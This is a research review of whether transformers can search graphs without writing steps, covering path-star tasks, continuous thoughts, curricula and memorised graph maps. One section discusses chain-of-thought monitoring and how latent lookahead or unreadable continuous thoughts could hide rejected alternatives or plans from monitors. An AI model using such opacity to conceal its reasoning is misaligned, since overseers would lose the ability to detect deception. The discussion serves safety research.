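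Even with good training data, transformers struggled to learn to search larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models on balanced graphs, using 14 random starting points for each graph size and 236 million examples per run. As the maximum size rose towards 50 nodes, the share of runs that learned the task fell almost to zero. They then kept the maximum at 31 nodes and varied the model from 0.9 million to 60 million parameters. Larger models reached a plateau sooner but needed at least as much training to get past it. Saparov and colleagues conclude that scale won't produce robust search, but their evidence doesn't establish this because their largest model was tiny by commercial standards.

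*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for this kind of difficulty. In its cycle task, a graph is either one loop of 2n nodes or two separate loops of n nodes, and the model must determine whether two given nodes are connected. Every node has two neighbours, so counting edges doesn't help. Any n − 1 edges look the same in both cases, so a model that uses fewer than n edges together can do no better than chance.

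They define the globality degree as the smallest number of input tokens that gives useful information about the answer, beyond how often each token occurs. They conjecture that a transformer can learn a task efficiently only if this number stays constant as the problems get larger. They prove, under technical assumptions, that training fails on one variant of the cycle task. In their experiments, the training needed rose steeply with n, and a model with 10 million parameters failed to learn loops of seven nodes in 100,000 steps. Depth is unlikely to be the obstacle, since a distance of seven is within the limit for even two layers in Ye's simplified transformer.

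This is the same kind of all-or-nothing problem that Bachmann and Nagarajan describe for the leading node. Mixing lookaheads probably helps for the same reason that mixing arm lengths does.

Abbe and colleagues found that writing out intermediate steps makes global problems easier to learn, as long as the training examples show suitable steps and each step depends on only a few tokens. Giving the model space to write without showing it what to write isn't enough.

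Saparov and colleagues had less success training models to write out a depth-first search, which follows one route until it ends and then backs up to try another. Three layers were enough for every graph size they tested, but larger graphs still took more training, and bigger models needed fewer examples but more total compute. A version that alternated between choosing a visited node and choosing one of its unvisited children had similar problems, possibly because the model must compare the list of edges with everything visited so far to decide where to go next, so each step also gets harder as the graph grows.

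### Continuous thoughts

A model can also take more steps without writing anything, by feeding its final vector back in as the next input. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), by Shibo Hao and colleagues, introduced a method called Coconut that does this. Each vector fed back, or continuous thought, takes another forward pass. A vector might represent several nodes at once, whereas a written token can name only one. Hao and colleagues suggested that Coconut uses this to perform a breadth-first search, which extends all possible routes one step at a time.

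Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, prove that a two-layer transformer could work this way. If V is the set of nodes reachable within c steps, |V| is their number and u(v) is the vector for node v, then the model's c-th thought is

(sum of u(v) for every v in V) / √|V|

To produce the next thought, the model attends to every edge that starts at a node in this set and adds the node at the other end. Searching a graph of diameter D takes D thoughts. The best known result for written reasoning in a fixed-depth transformer requires on the order of n² steps for n nodes, though a better method might exist. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) makes a similar point about computation in general. The number of continuous thoughts needs to grow only with the longest chain of dependent steps, while the paper's construction for written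 reasoning uses a number of steps proportional to the whole computation.

Zhu and colleagues then trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA, a dataset of questions about which of two nodes is reachable from a given start. With continuous thoughts, it was almost always right, while a 12-layer model with written reasoning got 83%. Guessing would give 50%. The training examples showed only one correct path, yet the thoughts also resembled the vectors of other reachable nodes. (*Emergence of Superposition* (2025) analyses how this can happen during training.) The model still attended more to the correct path, whose edges received an average attention score of 2.23 at the fourth thought, compared with 0.29 for all edges from reachable nodes.

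Models that start from an ordinary language model seem to behave differently. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, trained both kinds on ProsQA and then removed their continuous thoughts:

| Model | Accuracy with thoughts | Accuracy without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2 135M, fine-tuned | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| 2 layers, from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
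| 12 layers, from scratch | 91.2% | 34.1% |

The fine-tuned GPT-2's thoughts favoured the final answer from the beginning, with no sign of intermediate steps. In the two-layer model trained from scratch, each thought favoured the correct next node but also gave substantial probability to its wrong neighbours. This model needed its thoughts, but its 13.8% accuracy without them exaggerates how much. Guessing between the two options would give 50%, so the model must often have given neither as its answer, perhaps because the input was unlike anything in its training.

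Rizvi-Martel and colleagues describe the fine-tuned models as using a shortcut, but a model that answers 99% of these questions in a single pass might also be searching within its layers. They acknowledge that they didn't test this. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) makes a related criticism of the original Coconut study, which found probabilities that looked like a tree search but didn't show that the model needed them to solve ProsQA.

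The width of the model's vectors also mattered. A two-layer model with vectors of 768 numbers reached 96.0%, while a 12-layer model with vectors of 320 numbers reached only 72.4%, though both had about 15 million parameters. The 12-layer model did almost as well without its thoughts. Width would matter if a thought has to hold several nodes at once.

On school mathematics problems, where thoughts matter more, they can preserve several possibilities but don't keep adding to them. In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) let an improved version of Coconut take some steps as thoughts and then sampled 100 written continuations. The average number of different next steps rose from about 19 after one thought to 20 after two, then fell to 16 after five, whereas in a full breadth-first search it should have kept growing. The corresponding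 figures for written reasoning were all below four, so the thoughts did preserve more possibilities.

Latent reasoning can be incomplete even when there is only one chain to follow. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) tested CODI, another method that uses continuous thoughts, on chains of arithmetic steps. They could read every intermediate result from the model when the chain had two or three steps, but usually only the last one or two when it was longer.

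### Does computing every route count as search?

A model that merges sets works out the set of nodes that each node can reach, instead of trying one route at a time and backtracking. It needs the goal only at the end, to check which of the start's neighbours has the goal in its set. One could argue that this is making a map and looking up the answer rather than searching, because a search should be guided by its goal.

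Ye's method adds up powers of the table of edges, much as the successor representation adds up powers of the transition matrix. However, the transformer builds its map from the edges in the prompt when asked, instead of storing it beforehand, so its answer can change as soon as those edges do. Its first move also depends on which alternative leads to the goal, so the answer counts as searched in the sense defined earlier. Backward chaining meets the same definition, with the goal guiding every lookup.

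The objection matters more for larger problems. When a prompt lists 41 nodes, a model can work out what every node can reach. Chess has far too many possible positions to list or track, so a player has to choose which moves to explore. None of these graph models had to make that choice, so their success shows that transformers can learn exhaustive search on small graphs, but it is little evidence that they can learn selective search.

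The edge-counting rule never finds a route, so it is not search by any definition. It can give the same answers as merging on random graphs, but the two methods disagree on a graph made of two separate groups in which every node is linked to all the others in its group. Every node has many edges, so the counting rule treats the two groups as connected, while merging keeps them apart.

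## How many steps ahead can language models look without writing?

Small transformers trained only on graphs can learn to search them. *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models trained on ordinary text could also find their way through a graph. It used text versions of tasks like those in the revaluation experiments Ida Momennejad had led with people. A typical prompt describes a building, states which room leads to which and where the money is, and asks which way to go. GPT-4's average score fell from 0.99 out of 1 when the goal was one step away to 0.82 at two steps and 0.55 at three.

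On graphs made of densely linked clusters, the models invented links, took detours and went in loops. At its most predictable setting, GPT-4 failed all 30 attempts to find the shortest path into the next cluster, although the models could list the individual links correctly. Momennejad and colleagues suspected that the models succeeded on simple graphs by reusing a route already spelled out in the prompt.

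Today's models are far better than GPT-4, so these scores are of historical interest. They also don't measure how far ahead a model looks internally, because the models could write out a route before choosing, and because following a long path takes no lookahead if it never forks.

### A test with a one-node answer

In April 2026, Xu and colleagues avoided both problems by asking only for the leading node of a path-star graph. The model has no path to write, and it can't choose correctly without looking ahead. They switched off the hidden reasoning of GPT-5.4, the newest model they tested. Each model they trained saw arms of only one length, so it couldn't practise on short arms before moving to longer ones.

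The study measures difficulty by m, the number of edges on an arm, and calls these edges planning steps. A model that works back from the goal needs m − 1 lookups, so the three-edge arm 7 → 5 → 1 → 8 takes two. The study leaves out two-edge arms because they need only one lookup.

The graphs had two, three, four, five or ten arms. To compare them, Xu and colleagues convert accuracy into a skill score, which is zero for guessing and one for a perfect result. With d arms, it is

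skill = (accuracy − 1/d) / (1 − 1/d)

A model that gets 55% of ten-arm graphs right has a skill of 0.45 ÷ 0.9 = 0.5. A model passes at a given m if, for at least one number of arms, guessing would reach its score no more than once in 100,000 tries. On 100 graphs with ten arms, a model needs 26 right answers to pass, while guessing gets about 10. A model can therefore pass at a depth where it is usually wrong, or where it fails with every other number of arms.

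### Where the models stopped

The researchers tested each model after training on graphs with five different numbers of arms, and the table shows how many of these five tests it passed. The first model started from random weights, and the others were existing language models that they fine-tuned.

| Model | Training graphs per setting | 3 edges | 4 edges | 5 edges | 6 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
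| Transformer, 1.6 million parameters | 100,000 | 4 | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 5 | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 5 | 0 | Not tested |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 5 | 4 | 0 | Not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Qwen3-32B has 20,000 times as many parameters as the small transformer, but could learn to handle arms only two edges longer. Size helped more with the number of arms. The small transformer couldn't handle ten arms, even with only three edges each, because it never learned to output a neighbour of the centre, while all the language models managed this easily.

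During training, a model first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which gives chance-level accuracy. It then either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or memorised its training graphs and stayed at chance on new ones. The small transformer still didn't learn to find paths longer than three edges when given 16 or 32 layers instead of eight, more attention heads, or longer vectors.

Five edges may not be a firm limit for the large models. With arms of five edges, Qwen3-32B succeeded on graphs with four or five arms but failed on the smaller graphs with two or three, and GPT-4o failed only on graphs with four. If five edges were too deep, we would expect the models to fail with any number of arms. These uneven results look more like luck in individual training runs, so more attempts might have produced a success at six edges. GPT-4o was also trained on just 100 graphs per setting because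 of the cost, but Xu and colleagues doubt that more data would help much, since it didn't get the open models past their limits.

OpenAI doesn't let outsiders fine-tune GPT-5.4, so the researchers tested it by prompting alone. It passed at up to five edges with no examples in the prompt, and at up to seven with three solved examples. Fine-tuning worked at least as well as prompting for the other models, so seven is a lower bound on what GPT-5.4 could learn.

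The limit of five edges without examples depends on the strict threshold. At six edges, GPT-5.4's skill was between 0.10 and 0.23 for every number of arms, and with only 100 test graphs each, none of these scores passes the threshold on its own. Across all 500 graphs, however, GPT-5.4 gave about 207 right answers, while guessing would give about 138. That difference is too large to be luck, so GPT-5.4 had some ability at six edges even without examples.

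### Finding a procedure and carrying it out

Models trained on arms of five edges could also solve longer ones. Xu and colleagues took the version of each model that had learned its hardest setting and tested it on other lengths without further training. The paper gives inconsistent limits for the best models. Its abstract says eight edges, but its results section reports that Qwen3-32B beat chance up to three edges beyond its training length and GPT-4o up to four. Both had trained on five edges, so their limits would be eight and nine.

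Models trained directly on six, seven or eight edges never rose above chance. A model can therefore carry out a search it couldn't have learned from examples of that length. Xu and colleagues conclude that discovering the procedure is harder than executing it. A model that hasn't yet discovered it faces the all-or-nothing problem that Bachmann and Nagarajan describe. After that, a longer arm only requires repeating the same lookup more times.

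The models' mistakes on longer arms suggest that they work back along the arm towards the centre, one lookup at a time. Many of the wrong answers were nodes on the correct arm, but too far from the centre. If the arm begins 7 → 5 → 1, a model that answers 1 instead of 5 has stopped one lookup short. These on-path errors made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's mistakes, while models that had never learned the task didn't make them. They also explain why skill sometimes fell well below zero, since a model that always stops short does worse than one that guesses among the centre's neighbours.

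On-path errors were less common in the more capable models. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models learn several methods at once, but they didn't test this. They found that when the small transformer solved graphs with three or more arms, it directed a disproportionate share of its attention to the correct arm, starting near the goal in the early layers and moving towards the centre in later ones. When it failed, its attention was spread about evenly over the arms.

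### Writing the steps, then removing them

In a control experiment, all the language models learned within about 20 training updates to write the nodes from the goal back to the leading node. They were nearly perfect even on arms of 20 edges. As with Bachmann and Nagarajan's reversed paths, this doesn't show that a single forward pass could do all 19 lookups.

Xu and colleagues then tried to train the small transformer to do the written steps internally. They first trained it to write the whole backward path, then removed the first node from the required answer, then the second, until only the leading node was left. The model learned to solve graphs with two arms of up to six edges each, twice its previous limit, but got every graph with seven-edge arms wrong.

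The model still failed at four edges on graphs with three or more arms. So a model of this size can use a procedure it was taught instead of discovering one itself, but only on the simplest graphs. Xu and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the model's limited capacity.

### The path-star failure without the cheat

These results change how we should read the failures Bachmann and Nagarajan originally reported. The small transformer couldn't learn even their shortest arms, which had four edges. It had to predict only the leading node, so the Clever Hans cheat can't have caused its failure.

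The cheat could still matter when a model has to predict the whole path, because it leaves the model no useful feedback from the later nodes. The models that Xu and colleagues trained never had that feedback. Those models' failure supports the claim that the leading node is hard to learn on its own, but it also fits Frydenlund's view that removing the cheat isn't enough and that a model needs easier problems to learn from.

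Teacherless training supplies such problems and was enough for GPT-2 Large to learn arms of four edges. Qwen2.5-7B, about ten times as large, didn't learn them from the leading node alone. The comparison is loose, since GPT-2 Large trained on 20 times as many graphs.

### Training from easy to hard

Another way to supply easier problems is to mix depths, which let Saparov's small transformers solve graphs with lookaheads well above ten. Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, tried this on pretrained language models. (Saparov is one of them, but this is a different Huang from the one who studied multi-token prediction.)

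The problems are proofs written in English with invented words. A prompt might contain the fact that Alice is a zorbi and rules of the form "if Alice is an X, then Alice is a Y". The model has to name the next step towards a stated conclusion. Each rule is an edge of a graph. In the hardest problems, two chains of equal length start from the same point, and only one leads to the conclusion.

Training ran in stages. The first used lookaheads from one to eight, and each later stage raised the maximum by eight while keeping the easier problems. The model moved to the next stage when it got 98% of recent problems right. The number of invented words also started small and grew, so that early on the model saw each word in many different problems.

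With this curriculum, Qwen3-0.6B reached 98% accuracy on problems with lookaheads of up to 256. Without the stages, it reached about 45% with the same amount of computation, no better than choosing between two chains at random. When the maximum lookahead was 128 or less, the model also reached 98% by training on the full range from the beginning, though it needed 1.25 to 2.27 times as much computation. The order of training therefore became essential somewhere between 128 and 256.

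This model has 28 layers, so it can't follow 256 edges at one edge per layer. It could cover that distance by merging reachable sets, since doubling one edge eight times gives 256. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) similarly concludes that two layers are enough for depth-first search, and that each further layer doubles how far the model can check before it makes a move. Huang and colleagues measured accuracy and didn't trace the method their model used. Still, a shortage of layers is unlikely to have stopped a model as deep as Qwen3-32B at five edges.

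The curriculum gave diminishing returns. If C is the computation used so far and L is the largest lookahead the model has mastered, the progress of each model fitted the curve

L = Lmax × (1 − exp(−(C/C₀)ᵏ))

where Lmax is a ceiling that L approaches but never exceeds, and C₀ and k are constants that set the shape of the curve. For Pythia, a family of models trained on the same text, the estimated ceiling was 51 with 410 million parameters, 82 with 1.4 billion and 235 with 2.8 billion. The middle estimate is the most convincing, because that model actually reached 75 and had almost stopped improving. The largest had reached only 133, so its ceiling is mostly extrapolation.

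Scale clearly helped here, whereas it had done little for Saparov's small models. But size isn't the only influence. Qwen3-0.6B had an estimated ceiling of 324, higher than any Pythia model's. When Huang and colleagues trained the same architecture from random weights, the estimate fell to 120. Pretraining on text apparently gives a model something it can reuse in search.

When the maximum lookahead rose by 64 at each stage, training stalled at 128; raising it by one avoided the stall, but training was much slower. This fits the idea that a model extends a procedure it already has, as long as the next problems are only a little harder.

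Some of the ability carried over to other tasks. On 11 of 14 reasoning benchmarks, Qwen3-1.7B trained in stages up to a lookahead of 48 did better than a version trained without stages. The largest gain was on ProofWriter, a test of logical deduction, where accuracy was 54.9% with stages and 40.6% without. The model trained in stages scored slightly lower on NLGraph, a set of graph problems in ordinary language, though the difference could be due to chance. Each result comes from a single training run.

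### Does complex reasoning have to be written down?

Xu and colleagues conclude that if limits like the ones they found apply beyond graphs, a plan with many dependent steps would have to be either taught explicitly or written out in the model's chain of thought. Developers can have people or another model read the chain of thought for signs of deception or harmful plans. This monitoring is more reliable if the model has to write out its reasoning to succeed than if it merely tends to, because further training could remove the tendency.

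In a related argument based on model architecture, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*) define opaque serial depth as the longest chain of dependent operations a model can perform between two readable points, such as written tokens. Each operation they count uses at most two numbers. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because a machine can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results.

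For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they calculate that the depth is at most

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens. At the model's maximum length, this comes to 11,662. One lookup takes many such operations, so the figure doesn't mean that the model can search thousands of steps ahead. It is also an upper bound, and it is much too high to explain why models stop at five or seven edges.

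The measure is more useful for comparing architectures. Making the text a thousand times longer adds only about 200 to the bound for Gemma 3 27B, because attention processes tokens in parallel. In a recurrent network, the bound grows in proportion to the number of tokens. By this measure, a model that feeds its vectors back as continuous thoughts can also build much longer chains, if nobody can read those thoughts. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a similar measure that, for a standard transformer, is proportional to the number of layers. A looped transformer, which GPT-6 Astra reportedly is, can do more computation between tokens than its number of separate layers suggests.

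The limits that Xu and colleagues found apply when every training problem has the same depth and the model gets feedback only on its final answer. Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?*, that models trained on star graphs with only the final answer stopped at two or three lookups, while models trained with supervision on the intermediate steps reached as many as 31. The curriculum used problems of varying difficulty without supervising the intermediate steps.

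Ordinary training data also contains problems of varying difficulty, so a model might learn to look further ahead without anyone intending it, though it is unclear how far. Huang and colleagues point out that problems with a very large lookahead are rare in real data, so they had to generate their own. A model therefore seems unlikely to reach a lookahead of 256 by accident, though it could plausibly reach more than five.

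Shortcuts also weaken the argument. Unlike star graphs, real problems often contain cues, and a model may have seen a similar plan in training. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model could use such cues to partly get around the limit. A model that recalls a familiar ten-step plan doesn't have to discover it, so it may not need to write out the derivation. The limits are evidence about plans that a model has to work out from scratch.

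Even a short lookahead could make written reasoning less informative, since a model can look ahead again at every token. Huang and colleagues see lookahead as an advantage, because a model that recognises a dead end in advance doesn't have to write it out and then backtrack. But a monitor would then see the step the model chose without the alternatives it rejected.

Results from other tasks mostly suggest that models plan only a short way ahead without writing. On factual questions, models before GPT-6 Astra had little success beyond three hops. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* studied Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were better at preparing for a coming word, such as writing "an" because "accountant" would come next. When completing rhyming couplets, the models often chose a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. Steps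 in these tasks aren't counted the same way as steps in a star graph, so the results support the general conclusion but not a specific limit on the number of steps.

The seven-edge limit is probably out of date for the best models, since it comes from GPT-5.4, which dates from March 2026. Seven edges require six lookups, and GPT-6 Astra has since followed chains of up to ten lookups without written reasoning. If Astra can chain lookups as well on a star graph, it should manage arms of 11 edges, although it would first have to work out that it should start from the goal. Outsiders could test this without fine-tuning Astra, because GPT-5.4 reached seven edges with prompts that contain only three solved examples and require a single number as the answer.

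## What changes when the graph is stored in the model's weights?

When the prompt lists the edges of a path-star graph, a transformer trained by next-token prediction picks an arm at random, even if there are only two. But Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that similar models could pick the right arm out of 10,000 after memorising the graph's edges in their weights. The graph stayed the same throughout training, so the models could do much of the computation needed to find a path before they were asked for one.

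### Memorising one enormous graph

Training mixed two types of example. In edge examples, the model received a node and had to output a neighbour. These examples covered every edge in both directions. In path examples, the model received the node at the end of an arm, followed by a few meaningless pause tokens, and had to output the whole path from the centre. The path examples covered three-quarters of the arms. The test used the other arms, which had appeared in training only as separate edges.

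The graphs had 5,000 arms of five nodes, 10,000 arms of six nodes, or 10,000 arms of ten nodes, counting the centre. A random choice of arm would have at most a 1 in 5,000 chance of being right. A 12-layer transformer did far better, reaching 100% accuracy on unseen arms in the best cases. Mamba, the recurrent model that had also failed on the original task, succeeded too.

The Clever Hans cheat is available here as well, so training on the later nodes should not help the model learn the leading one. The models learned the nodes in no particular order, and they still succeeded when trained on the leading node alone. If the later nodes had supplied useful feedback, perhaps because the cheat takes longer to learn from memorised edges, the models should have learned the path from the far end backwards, as GPT-2 Large did with teacherless training. The leading node must therefore be much easier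 to learn when the graph is in the weights.

Other changes to the training show what this success depends on:

| Change to the training | Result on unseen arms |
|---|---|
| Only the leading node counts towards the loss | Up to 100% correct |
| Node vectors frozen at their random starting values | Failure, even after 50,000 passes through the data |
| Edges first, then the leading node | High accuracy, but only briefly |
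| Edges in the outward direction only | Poor accuracy in both directions |
| Edges in the inward direction only | Failure from the centre outwards, some success from the end inwards |

The results for one-way edges resemble the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned to produce B from A can't produce A from B. The pause tokens mattered less because they mainly sped up learning.

The models also beat chance on a harder graph in which every node between the centre and the ends has two children. They did worse when test paths lay in branches that no training path had entered.

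### A lookup table or a map

Noroozizadeh and colleagues explain the success by contrasting two ways to store a graph. In associative memory, each node has an arbitrary vector, and a separate matrix W records which nodes are neighbours. If x(u) is the vector for node u, the model's score for v as a neighbour of u is

score(u, v) = x(u)ᵀ W x(v)

The score is high only if the graph contains an edge between u and v. In the arm 7 → 5 → 1 → 8, a model with this kind of memory must look up 1 from 8 and then 5 from 1. An arm of ten nodes takes eight such lookups in a row. This is the same all-or-nothing problem as in the prompt version of the task.

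In geometric memory, the vectors themselves hold the structure of the graph, and the score is simply

score(u, v) = x(u) · x(v)

Nodes on the same arm have similar vectors, even if they are many edges apart. Suppose that each vector has three numbers, one for each arm in the earlier example, and that the vector for node 8 is (0.1, 0.9, 0). With some invented values for the neighbours of node 7, the scores might be:

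| Neighbour of 7 | Vector | Score with node 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 0.18 |
| 5 | (0, 0.8, 0.2) | 0.72 |
| 3 | (0.1, 0, 0.9) | 0.01 |

The model can pick node 5 in one step, and a longer arm would not make the choice any harder.

The trained models' vectors fit this description. The vector for the end of an arm was closer to the vector for its own leading node than to those for the leading nodes of other arms, even on arms left out of the path examples. The same pattern appeared in models trained only on edges. Freezing the vectors prevents the model from building such a map in them, which would explain why training failed when they were frozen. Noroozizadeh and colleagues regard that failure as preliminary evidence. A more direct test would be to swap the vectors for the ends of two arms and see whether the model's choices swap too.

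If this account is right, the model does little searching when it receives a question. It compares the available first moves using a summary of the whole graph that it built during training. By the definitions used here, this is closer to recall than to search.

### Where the map comes from

It is not obvious why a model trained only on edges would learn which nodes are far apart. To see how it might, Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied a simpler network with node vectors but no separate matrix W. Its vectors settled into a few broad patterns over the graph, known as the leading eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a pattern of values, one per node, that multiplication by a matrix only rescales.

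Suppose one step along the graph's edges multiplies a broad pattern by 0.9 and a finer one by 0.5. After ten steps, about 35% of the broad pattern remains, but only about 0.1% of the finer one. The broad patterns are therefore the ones that describe how distant nodes are connected. In a path-star graph, a broad pattern might be positive along one arm and negative along another.

Let V be the table of node vectors, P the true probabilities of stepping from each node to each neighbour, and Q the model's predictions of them. With learning rate η, each training step changes V by

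ΔV = η C V, where C = (P − Q) + (P − Q)ᵀ

In experiments on small graphs, the finer patterns faded from V while C changed until multiplying it by the remaining patterns gave zero. V then stopped changing. This happened although each vector had 100 numbers, more than the graph had nodes, and nothing in the training penalised complexity. The evidence is mostly experimental, with only a partial proof.

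The simpler network can't store an ordinary lookup table, so it doesn't explain why a transformer would learn a map instead. The usual explanations don't work well either. The models are large enough to store the table, and for a path-star graph the table takes about as much information to describe as the map. The table is also easier to learn. On tiny graphs, a wide network with frozen vectors learned it in two training steps, while the map took about 100 steps to form.

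Models do not always form a map. On a small ring of nodes, large initial vectors and a low learning rate produced a pure lookup table, while a higher learning rate produced a map. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that transformers use a mixture of the two, since their maps are less orderly than those of the simpler network. They also caution that their results may not extend to natural language, because they tested only small models and artificial graphs.

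### Is geometric memory a successor representation?

The successor representation, M = (I − γP)⁻¹, also turns one-step links into a summary of many steps, and it amplifies the same broad patterns most. If P multiplies a pattern by μ, M multiplies it by 1/(1 − γμ). With γ = 0.9, that factor is 10 when μ = 1 and about 1.8 when μ = 0.5.

The link is only an analogy. Noroozizadeh and colleagues base their account on methods for representing graphs as vectors, not on reinforcement learning. M also stores exact discounted counts of future visits, which depend on the direction of travel and the agent's policy, whereas geometric memory stores approximate closeness, which comes from fitting the edges and doesn't depend on any policy.

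The analogy suggests a revaluation test. After training a model, researchers could swap two edges in the example graph so that 5 leads to 6 and 3 leads to 1. The path to node 8 would become 7, 3, 1, 8. If they then retrained the model only on the new edges, a model that chains lookups should trace back from 8 to 1 to 3 and correctly choose 3. A model that relies on its map might still choose 5, because nothing in the new training directly moves the vector for node 8. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also suspect that geometric storage makes individual facts harder to edit, since each vector reflects many facts.

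### Routes that training never joined

In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) had reached a more pessimistic conclusion about memorised graphs. They trained transformers on routes through a fixed directed graph, with each example giving a start, a goal and a route between them. They then tested the models on finding routes between new pairs of nodes.

They prove that a one-layer transformer can solve this task if its vectors are large enough. It needs one table of the edges and another of which nodes lead to which goals. In their simplified model, the probability of choosing node k next is proportional to

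exp(E[current node, k] + R[goal, k])

Training fills in E, the table of edges, from the steps in the training routes. It fills in R's entry for a goal and a node k only if a training route to that goal passed through k. A route's starting node doesn't count, because the model never has to choose it as a next step.

A graph of five nodes might have the training routes A → B → C, B → C → D and A → E. In the test, the model has to find a route from A to D. The edges of A → B → C → D are all in the training data, but no single training route contains all three.

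| Possible next node | Edge from A? | Recorded as leading to D? | Right choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| D | No | Yes | No |
| E | Yes | No | No |

No node has both an edge from A and a record of leading to D, so the model has no basis for choosing B over the dead end at E. Next-token training won't add the missing record. B is never the next step in a training route to D, so training examples with that goal only lower B's score. The usual learning rule for the successor representation could fill this gap, because it updates the predictions for A from those already stored for B.

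On graphs with 100 to 500 nodes, larger transformers had the same difficulty joining routes, and extra layers helped only slightly. In one-layer models, the weights for connections absent from the training data looked almost the same as those for nodes with no connection between them.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that their models did better because they memorised the edges separately as well as learning paths. That can't be the whole explanation, because a 2025 extension of *ALPINE* always included every edge as a one-step route, and next-token training still had trouble joining routes. But those one-step routes ran only forwards, while training on the large path-star graphs also required backward edges. Adding backward edges to the *ALPINE* task would test whether this is the important difference.

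### How predicting two steps ahead helps

*Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes that extension, which trains the model to predict the next two nodes. An added transfer layer turns the model's scores for the next node into scores for the node after that. To do this well, the layer has to learn which nodes follow which, so it gradually becomes a table of the graph's edges.

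This can supply a missing record. Suppose the five-node graph gains a node F and the training route B → F → C → D. The transfer layer has already learned from A → B → C that B leads to C. On the new route, the model starts at B with D as its goal and has to predict C two steps ahead. It can raise its score for C by raising the score of any node that leads to C, including B. Raising B's score also records that B leads to D. When the model later has to get from A to D, B scores higher than E.

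The effect is fairly small. In a simplified model with 100 nodes, the average weight was 1.90 for an edge, 0.63 for a connection that appeared in a training route, and 0.34 for one that the model could learn only by predicting two steps ahead. With those averages, the probabilities of B and E would be 59% and 41%, instead of equal. The same mechanism can add false edges, though their average weight was only 0.16.

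Zhong and colleagues improved the method by giving the transfer layer the correct next node during training, so that it wouldn't train on wrong first predictions, and by replacing the simple layer with a small transformer. The table shows accuracy on graphs with 100 nodes. In grade 0, a training route to the goal had passed through the start. In grade 1, a training route to the goal had passed through a neighbour of the start. In grades 2 and 3, the model had to join routes.

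| Training method | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next node only | 92.6% | 86.6% | 63.8% | 30.8% |
| Two nodes, standard method | 92.0% | 85.5% | 66.4% | 36.1% |
| Two nodes, with both improvements | 94.6% | 90.1% | 72.6% | 43.8% |

The last row uses a six-layer transfer layer, and the model still fails on more than half of the hardest routes. The benefit also depends on having large enough vectors. On graphs with 300 nodes, the standard two-node method did worse than next-node training when vectors had 120 numbers (50.1% against 56.2% at grade 2), but slightly better when they had 320 (57.5% against 55.9%). On Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, both improvements together raised accuracy from 77.9% to 85.7% with the largest training set.

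The model doesn't use the transfer layer when it generates a route, so the improvement comes from a more complete stored map. It isn't evidence that the model searches further when asked for a route.

### Editing a fact as a revaluation test

Editing a fact in a language model is like rerouting an edge in a revaluation test. A two-hop answer that depends on it should also change, unless the model stored that answer as a separate fact.

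Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built *MQuAKE*, a benchmark that tests whether a model can answer multi-hop questions after some of its facts have been edited. In one example, the edits make James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and move his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The model must name the city where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters, which is now Beijing. They applied several editing methods to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that could recall every original fact in the chains. ROME changes the weights of one feed-forward block, MEMIT changes those of several, and MEND uses a second network to choose the changes.

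| Editing method | Recall of edited facts | Multi-hop questions, immediate answer | Multi-hop questions, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original facts) | Not applicable | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

Much of the failure seems to come from the editing methods, because the edited models also did badly when they could write out the steps. A stored final answer shouldn't prevent a model from writing down an edited fact and continuing from there. The low scores for immediate answers therefore aren't enough to show that GPT-J had stored the old answers whole.

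The benchmark can also make editing look better than it is. As in the earlier three-state example, the edited link may be the last one in the chain. The newly taught word is then the correct answer, and a language model can get it right just by repeating what it was trained to say. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) reports that the final answer is the object of an edited fact in 1,852 of the questions in the benchmark's 3,000-question subset.

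*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested two-hop questions separately depending on whether the edited fact came first or second. When it came second, ordinary fine-tuning scored between 81% and 89%. Questions that change the first fact and leave the second unchanged are more informative. For example, Shi teaches the model that a person is now a citizen of Japan, then asks who is head of state of that person's country. The table gives accuracy on 213 such questions, answered without written reasoning.

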